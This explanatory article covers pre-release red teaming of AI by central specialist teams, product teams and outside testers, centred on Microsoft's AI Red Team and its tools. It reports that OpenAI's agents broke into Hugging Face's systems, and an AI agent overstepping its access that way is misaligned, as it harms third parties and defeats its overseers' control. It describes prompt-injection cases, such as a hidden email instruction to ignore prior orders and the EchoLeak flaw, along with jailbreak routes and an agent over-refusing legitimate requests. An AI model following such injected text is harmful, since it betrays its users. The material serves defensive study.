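# Red teaming frontier AI before release: independent specialist teams and product teams

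## What red teaming before release is, and who does it

Red teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, as an attacker or an unlucky user might, to find its weaknesses. Companies that develop large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do it before they release a model or a product that runs on one. Some testers belong to the product team, the people who build, ship and maintain the model or application. Others work in a central red team, a specialist unit inside the company that tests the work of many product teams and reports to managers outside those teams. The rest are outside testers, such as contractors, research groups and government institutes.

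### The email assistant

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft, gives a hypothetical example of what red teams look for. An assistant that runs on a language model summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with a hidden instruction for the assistant to ignore its earlier orders and put a malicious link in the summary. The assistant obeys, and the user may click on the link. Security researchers call this kind of attack a prompt injection. It works because the developer's instructions and the material being processed both reach the model as text, and language models often fail to tell them apart.

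In June 2025 Cybersecurity Dive reported that researchers at Aim Security, an outside firm, had found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. It could have let an attacker steal an organisation's data by sending an email, without the victim clicking on anything. Aim Security named the flaw EchoLeak and told SC Media that it had a critical severity score of 9.3 (*Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

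The product team knows its assistant best. Its engineers know which folders the assistant can open and what a normal summary looks like, and they can rerun a test each time they change the code. They would probably notice if a filter started letting through messages it used to block. They are less likely to notice an attack that exploits one of their own assumptions, such as that emails never contain instructions the assistant might follow.

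A central red team has seen other products fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues report using hidden instructions in several operations to change a model's behaviour and to extract private data. In one operation, they combined several weaknesses in an application to run code and extract its users' data. People with that experience would ask what else the email assistant can access once it has followed a stranger's instructions.

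An outside tester usually starts with less information, often only the product as customers see it. But the outsider has no launch date to meet and can choose a target that nobody in the company thought worth the time. EchoLeak shows that an outside firm can find a serious flaw in a product already on the market, but it is weak evidence about the quality of Microsoft's own testing, because the public doesn't know how many similar flaws Microsoft's staff caught before release.

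### What red teaming is not

Microsoft defined red teaming in August 2023 as "emulating real-world adversaries and their tools, tactics, and procedures" to find risks and blind spots. It said that in AI the term had expanded to cover harmful content as well as security holes, and ordinary users as well as malicious ones. This broader definition includes testing whether a chatbot responds badly to a distressed person, even though that person isn't attacking it.

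Four other activities resemble red teaming, and companies often report them together with it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, scored the same way for every model. For the email assistant, it might be a thousand messages with known hidden instructions, scored by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, but they only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes far more human effort but can find new kinds of harm. In one of the Microsoft operations, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused illegal requests when they were typed but often complied when they appeared in an image. A text-only benchmark would have missed this problem. Once a red team has found such a gap, others can write benchmark items for it.

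Penetration testing is an older security practice in which specialists try to break into a computer system through technical weaknesses. On the email assistant, they would probe the login, the servers and the connection to the mailbox. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes how security red teaming expanded from isolated penetration tests to include physical security and the deception of staff. AI red teaming still includes penetration testing because AI products run on ordinary software.

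A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and so how much harm it could do without protection. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that a developer who finds high capability in such a field may add measures against misuse, such as making the model decline certain tasks. Red teaming tests whether someone can get round those measures.

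An audit checks an organisation against a standard or against its own promises. An auditor of the email assistant might ask whether the company ran the tests it had announced and who approved the result, without ever attacking the assistant.

Real programmes mix these kinds of work. OpenAI lists three forms of work with outsiders: independent evaluations of risky capabilities, reviews of its methods, and direct probing of a model by subject experts. The reviews are close to an audit, and the probing is close to red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues note that the field has no agreed scope or criteria for AI red teaming. They also think most of it is too narrow, and that a red team should question a project's assumptions from the start, including whether the problem needs AI. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it "red teamed" a model unless the company also says who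 did the work, what they attacked and how much access they had.

In security, a blue team builds protections, watches for attacks and responds to them. In an AI company, the engineers who train a model to refuse harmful requests or write the filters around it do much of this work. A purple team combines red and blue teams, so that attackers work with defenders and test each new defence with a new attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this may make a system harder to attack than a single round of red teaming does, partly because a fix can introduce new risks. They base this on experience and report no comparison of the two approaches.

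### The model and the system

A model is the trained network that takes in text or images and produces an answer. A system is everything the user deals with: the model, the developer's standing instructions, the filters, the databases and tools the model can use, and the software that connects them. Bing Chat, the search assistant Microsoft released in February 2023, was a system that contained the model GPT-4.

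Microsoft says experts red teamed the base GPT-4 model before the company developed Bing Chat. Later, a team of dozens of specialists spent hundreds of hours red teaming the new product, covering the entire search experience. The first round could show how people might misuse the model and what it was suited for, but Microsoft could check whether the search product's own protections worked only in the second.

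A system can be unsafe even if its model tests well, because the system has weaknesses of its own. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing application with an outdated software component, which a malicious video file could exploit to reach internal resources. Questioning the model would not have exposed this flaw. The engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. The risk also depends on how the model is used. The same model may help one customer write stories and summarise patient records for another, and a mistake in the records could do much more damage.

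A good result for a system doesn't show that the underlying model is safe. An email assistant may be safe because a filter removes hidden instructions, or because the assistant has no permission to send anything. Another company that builds on the same model gets neither protection. Testing the model alone can mislead in the other direction, because a tester may find a weakness that the finished product's filters would block.

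Testing a system is harder than testing a model. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that each step from model to system to several interacting AI agents adds sources of variation in the result. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the field has put most of its effort into models. Microsoft's red team is a partial exception, since many of its operations attack complete products.

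### From training to release

Red teamers can question the plans for a model before training begins. They could ask, for example, whether the email assistant needs access to the whole mailbox. Majumdar and colleagues would involve red teamers from this planning stage through six further stages: design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They criticize many AI companies for testing only what they have already built. In most companies, the model team handles the planning stage largely alone.

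During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. The model team can run automated tests on them while it is still easy to change course. Outside organisations have only recently begun to take part at this stage. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four of them, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One, Goodfire, is to analyse models during training runs. Another, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is to carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards. These are OpenAI's stated plans, and there are no results yet.

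Central red teams and outside experts more often start testing once the model works well enough to use. Testing and repair then alternate. Microsoft's staff, for example, attacked its Phi-3 models, retrained them and attacked them again over several rounds.

Next, a product team builds an application on the model by adding instructions, data and permissions, and systematically measures how the whole application behaves. This is the first stage at which anyone can test the complete email assistant, and a central red team that covers applications will attack it here. At the release gate that follows, a named person or body must approve the product before it can ship.

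Testing continues after release, when the most outsiders have access. Aim Security, for example, examined Copilot after its release. The product also keeps changing. Microsoft warned in an August 2023 post that developers may change an application's underlying instructions in response to feedback, so earlier test results no longer apply. Generative models also respond differently from one attempt to the next, and an attack that fails once may succeed later. For both reasons, Microsoft recommended several rounds of red teaming.

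### From war games to written promises

The name comes from military exercises. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian war game of 1812 in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the United States government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency used red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems. Part of this account relies on popular articles, so the details are less certain than the overall history.

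Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, when the work was mainly finding conventional security flaws and trying to fool older kinds of machine learning. Chatbots made red teaming a matter of public policy. In July 2023 seven companies accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and Microsoft (2023) published additional commitments the same month. A second round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), followed in September. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen organisations had accepted them, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more had joined by February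 2025.

| Promise | Wording on who should test | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "internal and external red-teaming", "drawing on independent domain experts" | New models more powerful than any then released |
| Microsoft, July 2023, for applications | "qualified experts that are independent of the product teams building those systems" | High-risk systems, before deployment |
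| Microsoft, July 2023, for models | "one or more independent experts, external to Microsoft" | New, highly capable models that Microsoft trains itself |
| White House, September 2023 | "internal and external red-teaming" | Models more powerful than the company's own best |
| AGORA copy, May 2024 | "internal and external red-teaming", plus outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Frontier models and systems, for severe and novel threats |

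"Independent" means different things in Microsoft's two promises. A new model must be tested by someone outside the company, while an application such as the email assistant can be tested by anyone Microsoft chooses who is not on the team that built it. Later in 2023, Microsoft described its own AI Red Team as "independent of our product-building teams" and presented the team's work as progress on the White House commitment. An in-house unit can therefore satisfy the promise on applications.

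Most of the companies already red teamed internally, but the joint commitments of July 2023 were the first time they had all agreed to let outside experts test their systems before public release, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The 2024 text goes further on consequences, since its signatories undertake not to release a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. It is looser on outside testing, and calls for companies to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". Neither text names a testing body or specifies how much time and access a tester should have.

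### Who does the testing in late 2026

Business Standard reported in November 2026, three years after the first promises, that "much of the testing" still happens within the companies that develop the models. It gave no figure, and nobody appears to have measured the share. A 2026 Fortune piece arguing for independent verification said that most expertise in the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, is also inside the companies that build them. Outside testing also depends heavily on the developers' consent. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described safety testing as relying on companies' voluntary work with third parties.

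The matter became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the heads of several leading developers signed a White House accord pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

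OpenAI's four agreements are part of the same effort. The company says its assessors receive some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

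## What a central specialist red team does

Microsoft's AI Red Team is one of the best-documented specialist units inside an AI company. Bullwinkel and colleagues published its method and several of its cases, Microsoft reports how many operations the team runs each year, and journalists have interviewed its leaders. Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have checked the figures or repeated the operations, so the public record is mostly the company's description of its own work.

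### How the team grew

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team in 2018 with cybersecurity experts, who looked for security flaws. At the time, Forough Poursabzi's researchers were separately studying whether generative AI, which produces text and images, could do harm even when nobody attacked it, according to Ray in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a Microsoft feature from July 2024. The two groups merged, and the combined team now looks for both security flaws and harm to people.

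Siva Kumar told Ray that he wanted a "one-stop-shop look at all the risks" before a product reaches customers. This might help if, for example, a stranger's message could make the email assistant send abuse to the user's colleagues. A security tester would call this a prompt injection, and a researcher on social harm would call it offensive content. If they worked on separate teams, each team might leave the problem to the other.

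Bullwinkel and colleagues give two reasons the work has expanded since 2018. Models can now handle images and sound and act through other software, and each new ability gives an attacker another way in. Microsoft has also built models into far more products.

Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins (add-ons that connect a model to another service) 16%, and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%. About three quarters of the products were therefore systems that contained a model, rather than models on their own.

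The pace has since increased. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) records 67 operations in 2024. They covered every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and every release in Microsoft's own Phi family. The team also tested some kinds of products for the first time, such as models that turn text into video or audio. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 100 operations in 2025.

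These figures measure activity, but one operation can cover several products, and Microsoft does not say how long a typical operation lasts or how many testers take part. El País' *Neurocientíficos, militares y hasta un preso* (2026), a Spanish newspaper report from March, still puts the total at more than 100 products, probably the old figure from 2024. The team tests only a small part of what Microsoft releases, since the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products in the year to June 2026.

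### From target to report

Microsoft sends its highest-risk systems and models to the red team before release. It describes the team's targets as novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios, so a routine update to an old product would not normally qualify.

One product that did get the team's attention was Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that Microsoft released in stages during 2026. It can send emails and arrange meetings for an office worker, and this ability to act for the user triggered a special internal review. The red team worked with the reviewers to identify the main risks, which were prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), harmful content and unreliable results. Cowork's developers then ran their own tests for those risks. Microsoft says the results showed "a higher degree of resistance", but it gives no attack success rates and does not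 say what the comparison was. In the published account, the specialists contributed mainly by identifying the risks that the developers should test for.

When the team plans its own attack, it describes the attack in five parts. Bullwinkel and colleagues apply this scheme to a test of whether a criminal could use a leading language model to automate scams.

| Part | Meaning | In the scam operation |
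|---|---|---|
| System | The model or complete application under test | A leading language model |
| Actor | The person whose behaviour the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Techniques | The methods used, and the steps that reproduce the attack | Getting the model to accept the task, then connecting it to speech software so that it could talk to a victim |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Safety training too weak to make the model refuse |
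| Impact | The harm that could follow | A person falls for the scam |

The team plans an attack in the reverse of the order shown in the table. It first decides which impacts would matter, then works out how someone could cause them. In the scam operation, the harm was a model talking people into risky behaviour. A scammer would want to speak to victims, so the testers used tools that anyone could obtain to give the model a voice and a way to hear replies. If they had started from a list of known jailbreaks, they might have stopped as soon as the model wrote a fraudulent message, without learning that it could hold the whole conversation. The operation was a proof of concept and did not measure how many people would be fooled.

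Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a team that starts with impacts is more likely to produce findings that correspond to real risks. This approach also helps testers notice that the same harm can have several causes. For example, a stranger could gain access to confidential emails through a hidden instruction to the email assistant or through an ordinary mistake in the mailbox permissions. A team with a large collection of prompt injections and no particular harm in mind might never check the permissions.

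Testers can only work back from harms they have thought of. According to El País, the team asks how people might use a system, for good or ill, months or years from now, but nobody can answer that completely. The team therefore explores as well as plans. For example, it found the weakness to instructions placed in images by trying a range of techniques on the same model.

Knowing what the system can do and where people will use it helps the team decide which impacts are realistic. A large model can often read text written in a code or an unusual format, so an attacker may be able to hide a forbidden request that way. A small model may not understand the disguised request, in which case testers would waste their time by trying it. Large models also tend to follow instructions more closely, which makes them more useful but can make them easier to misuse.

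The kind of person a tester imitates affects how seriously the team takes a result. Ray describes testers who pretend to be anyone from a teenager playing a prank to a known adversary trying to steal data. Some of the people they imitate mean no harm. Producing violent content in response to an innocent question is usually worse than producing it for an attacker after hours of effort, because far more people will ask the innocent question.

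The team describes its techniques with terms from two public catalogues by MITRE, an American research organisation, wherever they fit. ATT&CK covers attacks on conventional computer systems and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. This shared vocabulary lets security staff elsewhere in the company recognise what the testers did.

The testers prefer simple methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that real attackers generally choose simple techniques, such as rewording a request, and that red teams should do the same. Much academic research instead uses a model's internal values to calculate which change to the input will push it towards a forbidden answer, which takes computing power and usually requires access to the model's internals. The team has still had to learn about more technical threats. During 2025 it learned more about memory poisoning, in which an attacker makes a system remember false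 information, and about ways to detect hidden behaviours planted in models that anyone can download.

### Who finds the risks and who mitigates them

Under Microsoft's rule, the red team identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to mitigate them. Ray writes that the red team sends an issue to the Responsible AI Measurement Team, which evaluates how serious a threat it is, and that other experts then deal with it.

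A red teamer may show in a single conversation that a failure is possible, but the measurement staff need to know how often it happens. Microsoft describes measuring this with three AI models. The first is the product under test, the second plays a hostile user in many simulated conversations with it, and the third marks the harmful answers using instructions written by human experts. This gives the share of answers that are harmful, which engineers can measure again after they change the product.

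The red team leaves repairs to the product team, which knows the code and will have to maintain any change to it. Testers who had to repair everything they found would soon have no time for the next product, and they might be tempted to ignore problems that are tedious to repair. The separation also keeps responsibility with the people who chose the design. Siva Kumar told El País that responsible AI should be a foundation of development, not a filter added at the end. A company would find it hard to insist on this if product teams could hand their problems to a specialist unit.

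One drawback is that the people who understand an attack best don't design the defence. A product team under pressure could block the exact example in the red team's report and leave the underlying weakness in place. Microsoft reduces this risk by letting the two teams talk. Tori Westerhoff, who directs the red team's operations with Siva Kumar, says that her staff help the product team reproduce and mitigate the extreme cases her staff find.

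Siva Kumar also says that a product with serious unmitigated risks does not launch, but Microsoft would not tell the newspaper whether the team had ever stopped a launch.

### The staff and what they know

Microsoft does not disclose how many people work on the team. According to El País, the members include neuroscientists, linguists, cybersecurity and national security specialists, military veterans, and one person who had been in prison. In an April 2025 piece for SC Media, the head of the team also mentioned experts in biological weapons and social psychology. Westerhoff, whom Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation* identifies as a principal director on the team, studied cognitive neuroscience at Yale and worked for intelligence and defence agencies.

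Microsoft's red team gives specific reasons for needing several kinds of knowledge, but Microsoft has not published evidence that a team with mixed backgrounds finds more problems than a team of security engineers would.

First, some harmful answers look harmless to anyone without the right training. Most people can recognise hate speech, but far fewer can tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work or whether its advice on a medicine would injure a patient. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they relied on subject experts in several operations for this reason. An engineer might report dangerous advice as safe, or report a confident answer as dangerous when any chemist would know it was nonsense.

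Language is another reason. The team speaks 17 languages between them, and its head said in the SC Media piece that 95% of members speak more than one. Besides translating, the team has to decide what counts as harm in each political and cultural setting, because a phrase that is harmless in one country may be a threat or an ethnic insult in another.

The team's results on language are mixed evidence for this. When it tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, they refused harmful requests surprisingly well in all four, although their safety training had been in English. This suggests a company may not need to repeat all its work in every language. However, all four languages have plenty of written material for a model to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues say further research must establish whether the result holds for languages with less.

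Seventeen languages are also a small fraction of those Microsoft's customers speak. In July 2026, Microsoft acknowledged in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that many of the highest-risk failures require knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own". It announced gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and said it was building a network of outside specialists who could take part in operations. Microsoft now says that outside expertise is in many cases essential, whereas two years earlier Siva Kumar had presented the team as the place to get a complete view of a product's risks.

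### What PyRIT can and cannot judge

As the number of products grew, testing everything by hand became impractical, so the team built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, to automate part of the work. Microsoft released it in February 2024 for anyone to use.

A tester begins with an aim, such as getting the email assistant to reveal a private address. PyRIT takes opening requests from a stored collection, can convert them, for example by translating or encoding them, and sends them to the product. For attacks that take several messages, a second language model reads each reply and writes the next attempt. A scoring component then judges whether the attack succeeded, so the tester can concentrate on the conversations that look most serious.

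Automation gives the team wider coverage and lets it repeat an attack far more often than a person could. If PyRIT tries an attack a thousand times and succeeds twenty times, the team knows the weakness exists and roughly how often the attack works.

The largest example on record is the testing of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to El País, Microsoft's team used PyRIT to generate more than two million conversations in which one AI tried to trick another, running continuously for days. No human team could hold that many. But El País does not report how many of the conversations ended in a harmful answer, or whether they exposed anything that manual testers had missed. Many may have been small variations on the same few ideas.

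Scoring is the weakest part of the process. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models can judge fairly well whether an answer contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons. A mistaken judge can badly distort the results of an automated test, since it will make the same mistake in every conversation. Microsoft says that another of its teams, the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, which studies how to measure AI behaviour, also found "significant validity gaps" in common red teaming metrics and in tests where one AI system scores another.

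Microsoft considers human judgement indispensable in three areas: specialist subjects, differences of language and culture, and emotional intelligence. Emotional intelligence here means judging how a real person would feel about an answer. A model can pass every automated test and still produce an answer that disturbs the reader.

Westerhoff goes further and says that only the human mind can imagine risks that nobody has yet observed or defined. This is hard to reconcile with El País' description of the GPT-5 test, in which the attacking AI explored combinations that would never occur to a human. Both statements could be true if people choose the kind of harm and the software searches for ways to cause it. By 2026, though, Microsoft had an expert-supervised system that could turn a written definition of a risk into test questions and score the answers. The three areas are therefore better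 understood as limits of the present tools than as permanent limits.

### Two operations without an attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe two operations that show what specialists can add to a benchmark. In both, the testers imitated ordinary users who were not trying to break anything.

In the first, they examined how a chatbot responds to a person in distress. A tester played someone who was, for instance, having depressive thoughts, and exchanged several messages with the chatbot. In the team's scheme, the actor was the distressed user, the weakness was inadequate safety training, and the impact was possible harm to the user's mental health.

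A benchmark could usefully check whether the chatbot includes a helpline number in its reply to a fixed question about suicide, but a person in distress may never ask so directly. They may mention a bad week, then a lost job, then that they haven't been sleeping, and a cheerful reply to the third message could do more harm than anything the benchmark would catch. Offering a helpline at the first sign of sadness could also fail the user, who may stop talking. Before anyone can score these conversations, people who know how distress affects behaviour have to decide what a good answer would be at each point.

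By 2026, experts had still not agreed on how to define psychosocial risks. Microsoft was then part of a task force discussing the question at MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and the members hoped to produce shared benchmarks later. Red teamers had to examine conversations for these risks without an agreed standard.

The work is also hard on testers, who may read a lot of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams support their members' mental health and let them step away when they need to. Automation might spare people some of this reading, but it is least able to replace them in conversations like these.

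In the second operation, the team tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote descriptions of people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room, without stating anyone's gender. They gave each description to the generator 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

The repetition was essential because bias becomes visible only if the same arrangement keeps appearing. The generator has to give the boss some gender, so a single picture of a male boss and a female secretary doesn't prove bias. A filter that checks pictures one at a time for violence or nudity would let all of them through, since no individual picture needs to break a rule.

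A benchmark could easily repeat this test once someone had designed it. To design it, the specialists had to see that a harm could be spread over many individually acceptable pictures, and choose scenes where a stereotype was likely to appear. They also had to decide how much imbalance would count as a problem. The standard might be that half the bosses in the pictures are women, or that the share of women matches the real workforce, and a company has to choose one before it can call a result biased.

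The two cases are good illustrations of what a specialist can notice. But the team selected them for publication and did not run a benchmark on the same products, so we can't tell from them how often specialists notice something that a well-designed benchmark would have missed.

### Specialist units at other developers

Other leading developers also employ specialist testers, but they give them different jobs.

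Anthropic's Frontier Red Team concentrates on models, whereas Microsoft's team spends most of its time on finished products. In a March 2025 post, Anthropic described a year of the team's work across four model releases. Much of this work was capability evaluation, in which the team assessed model skills that could threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. In March 2026 Anthropic made the team part of the Anthropic Institute, a research group led by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders.

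Google's AI Red Team has a remit closer to conventional security. Google says the unit has the expertise to carry out complex technical attacks, based on what its threat intelligence staff see today and on what attackers might try next. Google also says the unit is important because real attacks on AI have so far been rare. Without the decades of break-ins that defenders of ordinary computer systems can study, defenders across the AI field have to get some of their experience from red teams.

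In its 2025 model cards, the documents that accompany each Gemini model, Google describes red teaming by specialists outside the model development team. The specialists share their general findings with the developers but not their test prompts, so that the developers cannot train the model to pass the test.

OpenAI has outside experts probe its models and its own staff attack finished applications. In December 2025 it described how its staff had tested Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. They trained an AI attacker by rewarding it for successful prompt injections, then used the attacks it discovered to strengthen the agent. This resembles Microsoft's work on GPT-5, although OpenAI was testing its own product.

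Meta's account is mainly about models. The April 2025 model card for Llama 4 describes regular exercises by a red team of specialists in cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning, harmful content and several languages. Meta uses the results to improve its benchmarks and the safety training data for the next version of the model.

In these documents, Google, OpenAI and Meta do not name the executive their red teamers report to. Microsoft calls its team centralised and independent of the product teams, but that description does not name the executive either. Google places its model testers outside the team that develops the model, but Meta's model card does not make clear whether its red teamers work for the managers whose model they test.

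## What product teams test, and how the work is divided

A central red team works on a product for a while and then moves on to another, while the product team stays with it from the first design meeting to the last update. The product team can therefore object to a dangerous feature before anyone codes it, repeat a test each time the product changes, and fix a fault the day they find it. They also have to do most of the testing, because a central team like Microsoft's can examine only a small part of what the company ships.

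### What builders can do that visitors can't

Builders can start with the design, using threat modelling to work out what an attacker might want from a product, how the attacker could get it, and what would stop them. For the email assistant, they would list everyone whose text the model could read and everything the model can do in response. If strangers can write to it and it can send messages, the builders can see the danger before they have a working product.

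Microsoft has developed threat modelling methods for AI agents. They cover misused tools, agents that gain more permissions than they should have, false memories, and agents that interfere with one another. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on this work, though attendance does not measure how well they apply the methods.

Product teams start early to limit costs. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), the most expensive safety failures almost always come from design mistakes that nobody questioned in time, such as giving an agent access to a tool without thinking through what could go wrong. By the time a red team finds the problem, the product is largely built and the product team has to redesign it. Microsoft bases this on experience and gives no figures.

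Clarity, a free tool that Microsoft released in May 2026, takes builders through such questions before they write code. In Microsoft's example, a team wants to let several people edit a document at the same time. Clarity prompts the team to decide what should happen if two users change the same paragraph, and whether users need to see each other's cursors or just to know that nobody will lose any work. Several AI reviewers then look separately for security problems, human error, hostile use and operating failures. Clarity stores the team's decisions and reasons next to the code, and flags documents that may need revising if the team changes its aims.

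Builders also know what their product is for. Copilot Health is a Microsoft service that answers health questions using a person's medical records and wearable data. Its team was concerned that users would leave out important facts, so they designed it to ask follow-up questions. Someone who asks about calf pain, for example, may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could change the advice. More than 250 licensed clinicians, along with members of the public, judged the service's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. A visiting specialist in jailbreaks might have accepted an answer that was factually correct but unsafe for the patient asking. Microsoft does not publish the clinicians' results.

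The last advantage is that product teams can fix problems as soon as they find them. The developers of MAI-Image-1, a Microsoft model that makes pictures from written descriptions, first tested it without filters and got some harmful pictures. They switched on filters for requests and pictures, tried hostile requests, and added more detectors for the cases that still got through. Then they ran a public benchmark and looked separately at child safety. They found that the model sometimes put children in a picture when nobody had asked for them, for instance when the request was for people jumping on a trampoline. They made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures.

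A visiting team could have reported the trampoline pictures, but the people responsible for the product had to decide how many harmless pictures to give up. Relying on their judgement is also a weakness of this kind of testing. Microsoft says the cases that remained after the benchmark were "highly ambiguous", but the people who built the model had an interest in seeing them that way. For the next version, MAI-Image-2, the developers checked more than 2,000 pictures by hand and found very few that were potentially harmful, though Microsoft doesn't say how many.

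### Tools for testing every version

Most engineers have no professional experience attacking AI systems, so Microsoft has built some of its red team's methods into software that product teams can run themselves. It also offers these tools to other companies.

Microsoft (2025) released a preview of one of them, the AI Red Teaming Agent, in April 2025 for customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. An engineer connects it to a model or application and chooses the kinds of harm to test for. The tool runs attacks from PyRIT, has another AI model score the answers, and produces a scorecard with the attack success rate. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the tool's documentation, recommends running it when choosing a model, after upgrading or retraining one, and before deploying the application. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) extended the tool to agents.

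The scans have limits. According to the documentation for the older version of Foundry, they test for four categories of harmful content (hate and unfairness, sex, violence and self-harm) and cover only text. In tests of agents, the data is artificial and the tools are simulated. Every simulated user is an attacker, so a scan can't measure how often an ordinary customer would receive a harmful answer. Microsoft also warns that the AI scorer can raise false alarms, and advises teams to review results before acting on them.

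Many failures are breaches of rules specific to one product. A customer service agent may be told to refund small sums, pass suspected fraud to a person and refuse everything else. An agent that politely refunds everyone would still pass a test for offensive language. ASSERT, which Microsoft released in June 2026, turns a team's written rules into tests. It expands the rules into a list of acceptable and unacceptable behaviours, which experts can correct, and generates conversations to test each one. It then runs these conversations with the agent and records what the agent does as well as what it writes. An AI judge marks each conversation and cites the rule behind its verdict.

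Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes a test of an AI travel agent that broke a rule in three of five scenarios (60%) and refused something it should have done in two (40%). Five scenarios are far too few to measure how good the agent is, but the example shows why a team shouldn't combine both kinds of failure into one safety score. Making the agent more cautious might lead it to break fewer rules but refuse even more legitimate requests.

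Microsoft compared ASSERT with a simpler method of its own on five kinds of behaviour and three models. ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. In a separate Microsoft study, the AI judges typically agreed with human reviewers in 80% to 90% of cases, while human reviewers agreed with one another in about 90%. Microsoft says that vague rules produce vague tests, and that a good result does not certify compliance or replace human review.

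RAMPART, released on the same day as Clarity, tests for problems that somebody has already found. Suppose the central red team discovers that a hidden instruction in an invoice can make the email assistant forward private messages. An engineer writes a test that recreates the situation and checks whether the assistant forwards anything. RAMPART supplies the attack methods and a way to judge the outcome. The test runs automatically each time someone changes the code, and if it fails, the team can block the change as it would for any other bug. Microsoft says engineers write the tests, run them and handle the failures, which reverses the traditional arrangement.

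Because a model's answers vary, RAMPART can repeat a test and require, for example, safe behaviour in at least 80% of the runs. An agent that obeys the attacker 30% of the time should fail this test, but it would pass by luck about 38% of the time with ten runs, and less than 2% of the time with a hundred.

Microsoft gives the 80% threshold only as an illustration. If an attack works in 20% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a scammer who sends five emails has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. A team whose agent can send confidential files would need a much stricter threshold.

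Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that Microsoft used RAMPART and Clarity internally before releasing them. In CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents*, Siva Kumar said that reproducing a reported weakness, finding variants of it, repairing them and testing again had taken a week by hand but only hours with RAMPART. The estimate is Microsoft's own, and CyberScoop gives no details of the cases behind it.

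RAMPART's coverage is most mature for prompt injections hidden in documents, emails and other material an agent reads. It also relies on PyRIT for its hostile tests. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* found PyRIT weaker at following an agent's changing state, attacking coordination between agents, and analysing behaviour over a long task. RAMPART may share some of these gaps. A collection of old findings mainly protects a product against the return of old problems, so somebody still has to look for new ones.

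### Dividing the work by risk

One way companies can divide the work is to have every product team test its own work and send only the riskiest products to the specialists. Microsoft does this, and its published figures show how selective it has to be.

| Number | Period | What Microsoft counted |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 2,500 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Reviews of generative AI features or products before release |
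| More than 450 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Reviews of sensitive uses |
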